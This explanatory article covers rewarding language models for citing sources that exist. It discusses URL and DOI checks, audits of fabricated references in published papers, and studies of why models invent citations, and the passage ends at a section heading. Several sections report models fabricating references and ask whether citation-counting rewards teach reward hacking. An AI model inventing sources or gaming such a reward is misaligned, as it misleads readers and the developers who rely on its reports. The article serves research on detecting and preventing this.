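# Rewarding citations that exist: source-existence checks as a training signal against fabricated references

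## What a source-existence check is and what counts as a fabricated reference

A source-existence check tests whether the document behind a citation is real. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes cite articles that nobody wrote and web pages that nobody posted. To train a model to stop inventing sources, developers can run the check on its answers during training and give it a higher score when the sources are real. The check takes little computation because a program can request a web address or look up a title in a catalogue without reading the source. But because the program doesn't read the source, it can't detect when a real document has nothing to do with the sentence that cites it.

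### Research agents and their citations

A research agent is a language model with access to search tools. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, describe its work as a loop in which the model can think, call a tool, answer or cite. After each tool call, software adds the result to the model's context and the model chooses its next action, until it writes the final answer. Their agent has three tools, which search the web, open pages and search the paragraphs of scientific papers. Research agents usually produce a long report that cites sources for many of its sentences.

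A citation in such a report can include a URL, a DOI (digital object identifier), and details such as the title, authors, year, and journal or conference. A URL is the web address of a page, and it stops working when the site's owner moves or deletes the page. A DOI is a lasting code for a document, most often a journal article. A registry links the code to a description of the document and its current address, so the DOI still works if the publisher moves the page and updates the record. Unless the software restricts what it can write, a language model writes all of these as ordinary text, and nothing ensures that they belong to the same document, or to any document.

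### How a reward changes a model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a program or another model scores it with a number called the reward, and training adjusts the first model to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Someone has to write the rule that assigns the reward, but the right answer doesn't have to be written in advance. A rollout is one complete answer that the model produces during training, including any searches it made along the way.

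Shao and colleagues trained their agent with a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples several rollouts for the same question and compares them with each other. In the usual form, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, each rollout *i* with reward *r* gets an "advantage":

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

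Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. In *ATTRICITE* (2026), an agent reads a passage with a missing citation and has to find the paper that belongs there. The training procedure samples eight rollouts per passage and gives each one of two possible rewards, depending on the paper the agent selects. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0, and three of the eight rollouts earn a 1. The average is then 0.375, and by the formula the three successes have an advantage of about +1.3 and the five failures about −0.8. If all eight had earned the same reward, none would be above or below the average, and the model would learn nothing from the passage. Similarly, a reward for real sources, used alone, can train the model only while some rollouts in a group score better than others on the check.

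### Fabricated references

A fabricated reference is a citation to a document that has never existed. Models produce them in several ways. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) mentions real author names attached to fictitious titles, and plausible titles that nobody published. These references are correctly formatted and fit the context, so a reader who does not look them up is unlikely to notice that they are fabricated.

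Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted 100 fabricated citations from papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. The detection company GPTZero had scanned 4,841 papers and found the citations in 53 of them, each of which had passed review by three to five experts. Ansari judged 66 of the 100 to be entirely invented and 27 to be mixtures of true and false details. One of the mixtures names nine power-systems engineers who did publish a paper together in 2020, but it gives the wrong title, volume and page range. The article it describes does not exist, so the citation counts as fabricated even though its authors are real. A citation that combines parts of different real works into a work that does not exist also counts as fabricated.

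Another of Ansari's mixtures is harder to classify because it cites a paper on reasoning benchmarks by its correct title, but omits two of its authors, adds another name and gives the wrong conference. The paper exists and is easy to find, so Ansari's 100 is a slightly broader class than strictly fabricated references. Ansari also sorted the citations alone, so nobody knows how far a second judge would have agreed. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for programs that verify references, may have the same problem with titles. It labels a citation as hallucinated when no authoritative database holds an exact or canonical match for its title, which catches plausible titles that match no paper but may also catch a real paper whose title the model got wrong by a word or two.

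### Five questions to ask of a citation

A careful reader can put five questions to any citation.

1. Does the link open? A URL or DOI resolves if it leads to a page at the time of the check.
2. Does the work exist? It does if somebody published or posted it at some time, whether or not anyone can open it now.
3. Is it the work named? The record that turns up has to agree with the citation's title, authors, year and venue. This is the identity match.
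4. Did the agent retrieve it? Provenance means that the document is among those the agent's searches returned while it worked on the question.
5. Does it support the claim? The document has to give evidence for the sentence that carries the citation.

*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), on the assessment of student dissertations, has a shorter list with three levels: references that do not exist (existence), references with corrupted details (identity), and accurate references whose text does not support the author's claim (support). The list omits provenance, which an examiner cannot check without seeing what a student looked up. The developers of an agent can check it because their software records every search.

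An existence reward is the part of a training reward that depends only on whether the cited sources resolve, exist or were among the retrieved documents. The program that checks this is called the verifier. A verifier that looks up titles or DOIs must also check, at least roughly, that the work it finds is the one cited. Whether the source supports the claim it is cited for needs a separate reward, which requires a person or program to read the source.

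In an invented example, a user asks whether compulsory bicycle helmets reduce head injuries, and the agent gives an answer with six citations.

- **A** is an open page of hospital statistics that supports its sentence.
- **B** is a city council's accident report. The agent read it in a search engine's stored copy. The council has since deleted the page, but the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, has a snapshot.
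- **C** is a journal article whose publisher refuses requests from programs. The agent saw its abstract in the search results.
- **D** is an open page about road resurfacing, which the agent came across in its searches and then attached to a sentence on skull fractures.
- **E** is a URL that the model made up, on the site of a real newspaper.
- **F** gives the correct title and authors of a real article on helmets, which the model recalled from its training, with the DOI of a paper on something else.

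| Citation | Link opens? | Work exists? | Work named? | Retrieved? | Supports the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: open, relevant page | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: deleted page, archived | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C: publisher blocks programs | For people only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D: open page, other subject | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| E: invented URL | No | No | No | No | No |
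| F: real title, wrong DOI | Yes | Yes | Not at the DOI | No | Titled article yes, linked paper no |

A verifier that only requests each link accepts A, D and F and rejects B, C and E. It catches the one fabricated reference, but it also makes two false rejections, counting real sources as fabricated, and accepts a page on road surfaces.

Better definitions fix some of this. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) call a URL non-resolving if it returns an error or fails to connect. Such a URL is stale if the Wayback Machine has a snapshot of it and hallucinated if not. Under that rule B is stale and E is hallucinated. C is not counted, because they excluded the kind of refusal that academic publishers often send to programs. By this measure, 3 to 13 percent of the URLs cited by the commercial systems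 they tested on one benchmark were hallucinated. The archive has gaps, however. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses much the same procedure but treats a URL without a snapshot as only likely to be invented.

Sources disagree about whether citation F is fabricated. The Lancet audit described below would record it as a reference error, since the article with that title exists and only the identifier is wrong. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, treats a wrong detail as an ordinary error if it still points to the same work and as a fabrication if it identifies a different real one, which makes F fabricated. Naboulsi concedes that this part of the scheme is the most open to the charge of being arbitrary. Ansari has a related category, "identifier hijacking", for a working identifier that leads to a paper with other authors or another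 title. In Ansari's example, though, the title is invented as well, so the citation is fabricated by anyone's definition. For F it seems clearer to say that the work exists and the identity match fails. A training reward can then penalise the wrong DOI without treating the article as invented.

### Two audits of published papers

Two audits from 2026 counted non-existent references in the published literature and reached very different totals. Most of the text in that literature still has human authors who are responsible for it.

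Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the first audit in *The Lancet* in May. It covered 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, dated January 2023 to February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the procedure. The team's software looked up the record for each reference's identifier and scored how closely its text matched the details in the citing paper. It ran mismatches through a series of filters meant to remove false alarms, then searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, four large catalogues of scholarly work. The team counted a reference as fabricated if it appeared in none of them.

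Among 97.1 million references, the audit found 4,046 fabricated ones, in 2,810 papers. In one paper on a urological operation, 18 of 30 references were fabricated, all on the paper's narrow subject and attributed to real urologists. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) puts the rate at about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers throughout 2023 and about 57 in early 2026, a more than twelvefold rise that began in mid-2024. The timing fits the spread of AI writing tools, given the months that papers spend in review. The audit could not establish the cause, and its authors also name paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts) and changes in indexing as possible contributors.

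The second audit examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central and three preprint collections (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN). Its conservative estimate was 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 alone.

The Lancet team classified individual references and counted one as fabricated only if it failed every test. The second team estimated the overall rate of hallucinated references. Some references have always failed to match any database because of typing errors, obscure venues and gaps in the catalogues, so the team took the unmatched share before language models came into wide use as the normal level and attributed the rise above it to hallucination. For example, if 2.0 percent of references went unmatched in 2021 and 2.2 percent in 2025 (invented figures), the estimate for 2025 would be 0.2 percent of all references, but it would not show which references were hallucinated.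 Constant faults in the matching cancel out, but the method assumes that nothing else raised the unmatched share in the meantime.

Coverage also affects how many fabrications an audit finds. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that the Lancet team started with 125.6 million references and checked only those with a PubMed identifier, which excluded 28.5 million. Fabrications are probably most common among the excluded references, because an invented article has no PubMed identifier and could enter the audit only if its citation carried another article's identifier or one assigned to no article. Google Scholar may have lowered the count further. The second audit found a growing number of entries there that match no real publication and appear only because other papers cite them. A search that accepted such an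 entry would pass a fabricated reference as real.

The second audit's wider range of papers doesn't fully explain the gap. At the end of 2025 the Lancet team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, or roughly one in 7,700 references, given about 39 checked references per paper. For most journals in PubMed Central, the second audit found rates of 0.11 to 0.24 percent, or one in 900 to one in 400. The periods may not match exactly, but on the same archive the second method still gives a rate roughly ten times as high.

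The Lancet team estimated its system's precision at 91 percent, meaning that about nine in ten of the references it flagged were fabricated. The team did not measure recall, the share of all fabricated references that the system finds, so its total is best read as a lower bound. The excess estimate is probably closer to the true scale, if its assumption holds, but it can't be used as a training reward because a reward has to be based on the specific citations in each rollout. A verifier for training has to check each reference individually, as the Lancet system did, and it can also miss an unknown number of fabricated ones.

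## Whether rewards that never check sources encourage fabrication

The case for an existence check is stronger if the rewards already in use encourage models to invent sources. Developers often train chatbots by having people or a language model choose between two answers, then making the chatbot more likely to write the kind they choose. If these judges prefer answers that look well sourced but don't look up the references, training rewards a convincing invented reference as much as a real one. The incentive to fabricate therefore matters most when the model has no real reference to give and must either invent one or cite nothing.

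### What raters and model judges prefer

Some evidence of how people reward citations comes from websites where users compare two answers and vote. On *Search Arena* (2025), which compares models that can search the web, answers with more citations tended to win. In a statistical analysis of the votes, citations that supported their claims had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant citations had one of 0.27, so users seem to have rewarded citations with little regard for their relevance. These are correlations, and heavily cited answers may have had other merits. In contrast, users of *SciArena* (2025), a similar site for questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations.

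Model judges are less consistent. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) examined four, all of which favoured answers with more diverse citations, by 5 to 8 percentage points. More citations had no significant effect on two of the judges, slightly lowered an answer's chances with the third, and lowered them by 12.8 points with the fourth. Not every judge, then, prefers the answer that cites more, although *BiasScope* (2026) lists over-reliance on cited literature among the known biases of model judges.

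There is better evidence that invented references pass as real. The four model judges could not look up sources, and the NeurIPS reviewers missed the invented references that GPTZero later found. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) tested seven models in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* and found that adding a citation to a prompt raised hallucination rates whether the citation was real or fabricated. Those models were not judging answers, so this is only indirect evidence about judges.

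### Missing knowledge and rewarded guesses

A simpler explanation is that the model doesn't know the reference and makes up a plausible one. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which opens with the example of non-existent article titles, argues that this follows from how language models learn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument.

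A model first learns to predict the text of a huge collection of documents. Some facts in that text follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays, and the model can only memorise them. The share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of how often the model will meet one that it has never seen. A model whose probabilities match the text well will spread its guesses over many plausible answers in such cases, and most of them will be wrong. For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove that

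*hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − correction terms*

The correction terms are small when the training text is large, each question has many possible wrong answers, and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear only once in that text, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The details of a little-cited article are much like birthdays, since its title doesn't reveal the second author or the page range. When the researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's own dissertation, each gave a plausible but incorrect title.

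A model that doesn't know a reference could say so, but Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess instead because of how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way. They propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating in the question how confident a model should be before it answers. Access to search doesn't remove the incentive, because a model can still gain by guessing when its search finds nothing.

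Their argument is mathematical, and they did not test it by training models under different scoring rules. The benchmarks they analyse reward a guess only when it is right. Judges who never check sources would create a stronger incentive to fabricate, because they can reward a citation even when its source doesn't exist.

### A pre-registered study

Naboulsi tried to separate missing knowledge from incentives as causes of fabrication, and publicly registered the hypotheses and analyses before running any models. Naboulsi then asked open models without search tools 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine, divided equally into three kinds. "Known" questions are requests for well-known works, and "obscure" questions are requests for real works cited only 2 to 49 times. "Unanswerable" questions have no correct source, so any source a model offers is fabricated.

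A model is unlikely to remember an obscure work and cannot remember one that doesn't exist. Naboulsi reasoned that if ignorance alone caused fabrication, models would behave similarly on obscure and unanswerable questions. If training rewarded fabrication, fabrication should increase most on the obscure questions, where a real source exists and a model is most likely to try to supply it. This second prediction is debatable, because a model that can't recall an obscure paper may be unable to tell it from one that was never written.

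The models came from three families: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each family supplied four checkpoints, or saved versions from successive stages of training:

- the base model, which has only learned to predict text;
- a version after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers;
- a version after training on preferences;
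- the final release.

Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, which gave 43,200 answers. One prompt was the question alone. The other three added a request for at least two academic citations, a statement that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation, or a request for at least three paragraphs with no mention of sources. Naboulsi's software looked up each citation in scholarly and legal databases. This check alone proved unreliable, so a language model with web search re-examined most of the results. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was fabricated, and an answer without citations counted as clean.

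Asking for citations raised the estimated share of fabricated answers from 34.2 to 73.7 percent in the post-trained models (all checkpoints after the base), but lowered it from 9.0 to 0.8 percent in base models. Length doesn't explain the increase, even though longer answers have more room for citations, because asking for three paragraphs produced a rate about 28 points lower than asking for citations did. Across all checkpoints, the statement about uncertainty reduced fabrication from 29 to 8 percent on obscure questions and from 55 to 14 percent on unanswerable ones. The models had the same knowledge under every prompt, so missing knowledge can't fully explain the fabrication.

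Fabrication also rose steeply during training. On obscure questions, it went from 4.8 percent in base models to 56.7 percent in the final releases. But the study did not find the predicted concentration on obscure questions. With twelve checkpoints, it had only a 73 percent chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, which raised the chance to 83 percent, and the estimate was then slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction.

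The timing of the rise also fits poorly with the incentive account. Compared with base models, the odds of fabrication were about 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning and 17 times as high after preference training, with no further increase in the final releases. Most of the rise therefore came while the models were imitating examples, before preference training. Preferences could still have contributed indirectly if the developers chose examples that looked well sourced.

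To see what a reward that never checks sources might favour, Naboulsi built a simple preference model using only the number of citations, their formatting, and how plausible the author names and venues looked. It preferred the final OLMo model's answer to the base model's in 86 percent of pairs. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, the figure fell to 52 percent, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. So a reward that counts citations would favour the models that fabricate more. This doesn't show that the developers of these models used such a reward.

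### Why base models fabricate so little

Base models rarely cite anything, and the study counts an answer without citations as clean. The table compares the base model with the final release in each family, across all four prompts. The last column is the share of fabricated answers divided by the share of answers with citations.

| Family | Answers that cite | Answers with a fabricated citation | Fabricated share of citing answers |
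|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% → 80% | 9% → 53% | 44% → 65% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19% → 84% | 9% → 41% | 48% → 48% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5% → 76% | 3% → 49% | 62% → 63% |

In two of the three model families, an answer with citations was about as likely to contain a fabricated one before post-training as after it. The comparison is rough because few base-model answers had citations, and those may concern different questions. Still, it suggests that post-training mainly made these models cite more often, which caused much of the rise in fabrication. Base models fabricated less when the prompt asked for citations because they mostly ignored the request and stopped citing altogether.

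Naboulsi later added more checkpoints, including another base model, Qwen2.5-72B, which cites heavily. Its fabrication rate rose from 47.8 to 71.7 percent when the prompt asked for citations, much as in the post-trained models. Naboulsi could not explain why this model differs from the other three base models, but the result rules out the general claim that base models fabricate less when asked for sources.

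### What models get wrong when they must cite

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) required nine models to list 5, 10 or 15 references from memory on each of 50 computer science topics, without the option of not citing. They checked the title, authors, year, venue and DOI separately. When asked for 15 references, every model gave the correct authors for less than 14 percent of them. A wrong detail doesn't always mean that a reference is fabricated, but the results show what the models remember.

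Post-training barely changed the accuracy of Qwen3-30B's citations when the base and instruction-trained versions had to cite the same number of works. For 15 references, the base version gave the right title 32.5 percent of the time and the instruction-trained version 34.4 percent. Their scores for authors were 10.3 and 9.1 percent. Accuracy fell as the list grew, with the instruction-trained version's score for titles dropping from 55 percent for five references to 34.4 percent for 15. The capability account predicts this decline if a model lists the papers it remembers best first and then runs out.

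Chen and colleagues then looked for the source of the errors inside one model, Qwen2.5-32B. The model has 1.77 million neurons, the small units that make up the network. For each citation detail, they picked between 30 and 224 neurons whose activity was associated with mistakes. Quadrupling the activity of the "title" neurons cut title accuracy from 76.3 to 4.7 percent, while switching them off instead raised it to 82.8 percent. Switching off the "author" neurons raised author accuracy from 17.5 to 23.7 percent. Switching off the same number of random neurons made the model worse.

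The test used only about 100 references per condition, and switching off the neurons for years or venues didn't help. The gains for titles and authors suggest that the model sometimes had a better answer available, either the right details or a paper it remembered well. The test doesn't show how the neurons came to play this role, which could come from the original training text or from later rewards.

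A related result from Naboulsi suggests that models could learn to leave out doubtful references. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. Given one fabricated and one real citation from the model, the classifier ranked the fabricated one as more suspect about 89 percent of the time. Naboulsi warns that this shows only that the model's internal activity contains a usable signal, not that the model knows a citation is fake.

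### An experiment that would settle the question

Naboulsi asks whether fake citations result from reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for, and concludes "possibly, but not proven". The main rival explanation is that post-trained models are better at following instructions. If a user asks for two citations and the model can't look any up, following the request will often mean inventing them, even if no reward favoured invented sources. The prompt for longer answers rules out length as the cause, but not instruction-following. The results cover only open models of 8 to 72 billion parameters working without search. The exact rates are uncertain because the language model that checked the citations made errors, and one person labelled all the examples used to test it.

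The study compared checkpoints that differ in much more than their reward. To isolate the reward's effect, researchers could train two copies of one checkpoint on the same questions and otherwise identically, giving one extra reward for unchecked citations and the other no reward for citing. If the first copy then invented more sources, the reward would be the cause. If both invented them equally often when asked for citations, missing knowledge and compliance with the request would be enough to explain the behaviour. A drop in fabrication after adding an existence check would not show that unchecked rewards had caused it, because a penalty can teach a model to drop doubtful references whatever led it to invent them.

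## Checking whether a cited URL resolves

To detect and penalise invented web sources, a training program usually requests each cited URL and checks the response. That response depends on how the website handles automated requests as well as on whether the page exists.

### The check step by step

The verifier starts by finding the addresses in the answer. For one of their two benchmarks, Rao and colleagues searched the text for strings that begin like a web address. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) wrote a parser that also recognises numbered references and footnotes, skips computer code and merges repeated links. A mistake at this stage can make a real citation look fabricated. The address of Wikipedia's article on the planet Mercury ends in a closing bracket, for example, so a verifier that drops the bracket will request a page that doesn't exist.

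The verifier then sends a HEAD request, which returns a status code and some details about the page without the page itself. If the server rejects it, the verifier sends a GET request, which browsers use to load pages. Rao and colleagues switch to GET after the codes 403, 405 and 501. Codes 405 and 501 mean that the server doesn't allow or doesn't support the method, so they don't show whether the page exists.

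Whether a DOI resolves depends heavily on the type of request. In *On the Persistence of Persistent Identifiers of the Scholarly Web*, Klein and Balakireva (2020) used a rented cloud server to request 10,000 randomly chosen DOIs in four ways. HEAD requests ended in a success code for 75.4 percent of the DOIs and plain GET requests for only 53.1 percent. Adding the details that browsers normally send raised the GET figure to 70.7 percent, and a Chrome browser controlled by a program reached 87.8 percent. Only 48.3 percent of the DOIs succeeded all four ways. That share rose to 66.9 percent when the requests came from the researchers' institutional network, which had subscriptions to some publishers. The figures are old, but a verifier on a cloud server can still reject an article that a reader at a university can open.

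Many servers answer with a redirect, which gives the program another address to try. A DOI link always redirects, because the DOI system forwards the request to the publisher, whose own server may redirect it again. Redirects are also common elsewhere on the web. Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024), in *When Online Content Disappears*, a Pew Research Center study, found that 32 percent of the outside links on news pages led to a different address. A verifier therefore has to follow redirects, and it should record where they end, since some websites send every unknown address to their home page.

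If the link fails, the verifier looks for a snapshot in the Wayback Machine to separate stale links from hallucinated ones. Rao and colleagues accept a snapshot from any date. They also released *urlhealth*, a short program that performs these steps and that models can use to correct their own links. According to its PyPI page, *urlhealth* waits ten seconds for a response by default and returns the status code, a verdict and the address of any snapshot.

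### What each response shows

A 200 status code means that the server returned something for the cited URL without reporting an error. The page may still not be the one the citation describes, and it may contain only a "not found" message.

A 404 code means the server found nothing at the address. Deleted pages and pages that never existed produce the same code, which is why the archive lookup is necessary. Nieman Lab reported in 2024 that ChatGPT was inventing addresses for some of Business Insider's biggest investigations. The investigations were real and the website was working, but readers who followed the links got a 404 page.

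A 403 code means the server refused access, perhaps because the page requires a subscription or because the server identified the visitor as a program. On the second benchmark that Rao and colleagues used, between 6.6 and 17.0 percent of each system's URLs returned 403, most of them from academic publishers. The code doesn't show that the article exists. A server can block a program before looking for the page, so an invented article address on a publisher's site may return the same 403 as a real one.

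Status codes of 500 and above indicate a server fault. If a statistics office takes its website down for maintenance during a training run, every answer that cites it will fail the check until the site is back up. Chapekis and colleagues treated several of these codes as signs of a dead page, but only after retrying with different browser details.

A timeout is the least informative result. The server may be slow or overloaded, or it may deliberately ignore automated requests. When Klein and Balakireva requested 10,000 of the most popular addresses on the web, 17 percent gave no response within 30 seconds to any of their four methods. If the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses, has no entry for the site, that is stronger evidence that the address is dead or invented.

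Researchers group these responses differently. Onweller and colleagues count a link as working only if their software can retrieve the page, so a refusal or a timeout counts as a failure, whereas Rao and colleagues set refusals aside. The table applies both rules to the first five citations in the bicycle helmet example, using the responses the cited servers would typically send.

| Citation | Response | Snapshot? | Rule with archive lookup | Rule based on retrieval |
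|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: open, relevant page | 200 | Not needed | Live | Works |
| B: deleted page, archived | 404 | Yes | Stale | Fails |
| C: publisher blocks programs | 403 | Not checked | Undecided | Fails |
| D: open page, other subject | 200 | Not needed | Live | Works |
| E: invented URL | 404 | No | Hallucinated | Fails |

Only the rule with the archive lookup separates the accident report, the journal article and the invention.

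### How often search systems cite dead or invented addresses

Rao and colleagues applied their rule to answers from ten commercial systems on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Two are deep research agents, and eight are chatbots with a search tool. All the models date from 2024 and 2025.

| System | URLs | Non-resolving | Stale | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
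| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
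| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

The paper gives the total as 53,090 URLs, but the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269. The larger figure probably includes URLs from some of the 13 systems that the analysis left out.

Google's deep research agent has almost four times the hallucination rate of OpenAI's. It also cited more URLs per question, 113 against 41, but volume alone doesn't explain the gap. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may combine patterns from URLs it has seen into plausible new ones, and that OpenAI's agent may allow only URLs it has visited. They could not check either idea without access to the systems. The pooled rate for the two agents is 10.7 percent, against 4.8 percent for the chatbots, and Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents hallucinate more. That conclusion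 rests on Google's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of the pooled URLs. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight chatbots.

The second benchmark, ExpertQA, has 2,177 questions from specialists in 32 fields. Rao and colleagues collected 168,021 URLs from three newer systems on this benchmark and found that 9.4 percent failed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5 percent for GPT-5.1 and 4.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But they took these URLs from each provider's record of search results, not from the text of the answers, so the failures are more likely to come from outdated search indexes and servers that reject automated requests than from models inventing URLs. If so, an agent that copied every URL exactly from its search tool would still fail the check on several percent of its citations.

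Onweller and colleagues tested more recent models, using their own research agent and 130 questions. Working links made up 100 percent of the total for GPT-5.4, 97.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 94.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models' links failed less often than those of most systems in the table, even though this test also counts refusals and timeouts as failures. But the comparison doesn't cleanly measure progress, because the systems in the table are commercial products with their own search tools. An agent whose tools cannot open a blocked page may also be less likely to cite it. Among the three open models, GPT-OSS-120B had 83.9 percent working links and Llama 4 Maverick had 80.8 percent. Pixtral Large had 100 percent, but it produced a properly cited report for only 17 percent of the questions.

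In a much larger count for the search-marketing company Ahrefs, *New Study*, Law (2025) examined 16 million URLs cited by six AI assistants and found that 2.38 percent of ChatGPT's returned a 404, against a baseline of 0.84 percent. Ordinary web links also break, so subtracting the baseline gives ChatGPT's excess, about 1.5 percentage points. The 404s alone don't show which links were invented.

### How fast real pages disappear

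Chapekis and colleagues sampled almost a million pages that the web archive Common Crawl had collected between 2013 and 2023, then tried to open them in October 2023. A quarter were gone, including 38 percent of the pages from 2013, 22 percent of those from 2021 and 8 percent of those collected earlier in 2023. They counted most timeouts and error pages that return a 200 code as accessible, so the true losses may be higher.

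Links that somebody chose for a page seem to last better than pages picked at random. The same study found that 5 percent of the outside links on news pages, 6 percent of links on US government pages and 11 percent of the reference links on Wikipedia were dead. *Perma* (Zittrain, Albert and Lessig, 2014) found higher rates in legal writing, where more than 70 percent of the URLs in the law journals examined and half of those in US Supreme Court opinions no longer led to the information originally cited. These figures include pages that still open but have changed.

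The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) compares several newer studies. The largest, from Old Dominion University, found that about 65 percent of 27.3 million URLs archived between 1996 and 2021 were dead in 2023.

An agent in training usually finds its sources through a current search index, and the verifier can check them minutes later, so its losses should be smaller than these. The losses grow if the developers save search results to make training cheaper and more repeatable, because after half a year some of the saved addresses will be dead, and a live check would penalise the agent for citing them correctly. Rao and colleagues faced a similar delay on DeepResearch Bench because they checked answers that other researchers had collected earlier.

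### Whether the measured rates are lower bounds

Gaps in the Wayback Machine's archive raise the hallucination rates that Rao and colleagues report. If a real page disappears before the archive saves a copy, their rule counts it as hallucinated. They acknowledge this overcount in a footnote but list it among their reasons for calling the rates conservative lower bounds.

The size of the error depends on the share of dead pages that the archive holds. Call this share *c*. If the archive has copies of half of all dead pages, then for every stale link the verifier finds there should be another dead page that it wrongly labels as hallucinated. In general,

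*real pages counted as hallucinated = stale rate × (1 − c) / c*

The Internet Archive checked how many of the pages in the Pew study its Wayback Machine had saved. In the general sample, 27 percent of the pages were dead, and the archive had copies of just under half of those. If *c*, the share of dead pages that are archived, is one half, then 5.2 points of the 13.3 percent of links labelled as hallucinated for Google's deep research agent would be real pages, leaving 8.1 percent. For OpenAI's agent, the expected number of unarchived dead pages would exceed the number of links labelled as hallucinated. All of its 3.5 percent could be real pages even if the archive held 65 percent of dead pages, and the rates for the two Claude systems would fall to zero at about 61 percent.

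Pages that a search tool finds and a model cites are probably better archived than random ones. The Internet Archive collected 88,000 outside links from 2013 New York Times pages. About 40 percent were dead, and the archive had copies of nearly all of those. This probably overstates its coverage of other links, because these came from newspaper pages it had already saved. With *c* at 95 percent, the correction for either agent would be only about 0.3 points. Depending on the size of the archive's gaps, the hallucination rate of OpenAI's agent could be anywhere from about zero to 3.2 percent, while that of Google's agent stays above 8 percent.

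The four GPT chatbots gave about 109 links that failed, and the archive had no snapshot of any of them. If many of those links had led to real pages, the archive should have held at least a few, so most were probably invented. But a systematic fault in the addresses, such as a tracking tag added to each, could also make every archive lookup fail.

The other reasons for the lower-bound claim concern links that a simple request can't classify. Rao and colleagues opened 600 such links from ExpertQA in an automated browser and report that 89 percent were live or blocked and 11 percent were dead. The 89 percent consists of 32 percent that opened and 57 percent that led to a paywall, a bot check or a rate limit. These blocks show that the website is operating but not that the cited page exists. Of the 383 links that had originally returned 403, all but one were live or blocked, but only 15.9 percent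 opened. The rest could include an invented address on a publisher's site, and not counting it as a failure would make the measured rate too low.

The audit also shows an error in the other direction. Its sample contained every kind of response that urlhealth leaves undecided, but the main study used a stricter rule that counted connection errors as failures. About half of the audited links with connection errors were live or blocked.

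Reddit needed separate treatment because it limits how many requests a program can make. GPT-5.1 produced 15,273 Reddit links, 18.2 percent of its total on ExpertQA, and many failed when the verifier requested them in bulk. After opening some individually, Rao and colleagues counted all the Reddit links as live. GPT-5.1's failure rate is 8.5 percent if they are counted as live, 10.4 percent if they are excluded and 26.7 percent if they are all counted as dead. The last figure is implausible, but it shows how much a system's score can depend on how one website is handled.

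The hallucination rates are estimates that could be too high or too low. Missing snapshots and rejected requests raise them, while invented URLs that return a 403 or a working page lower them.

### Pages that open but are not the source

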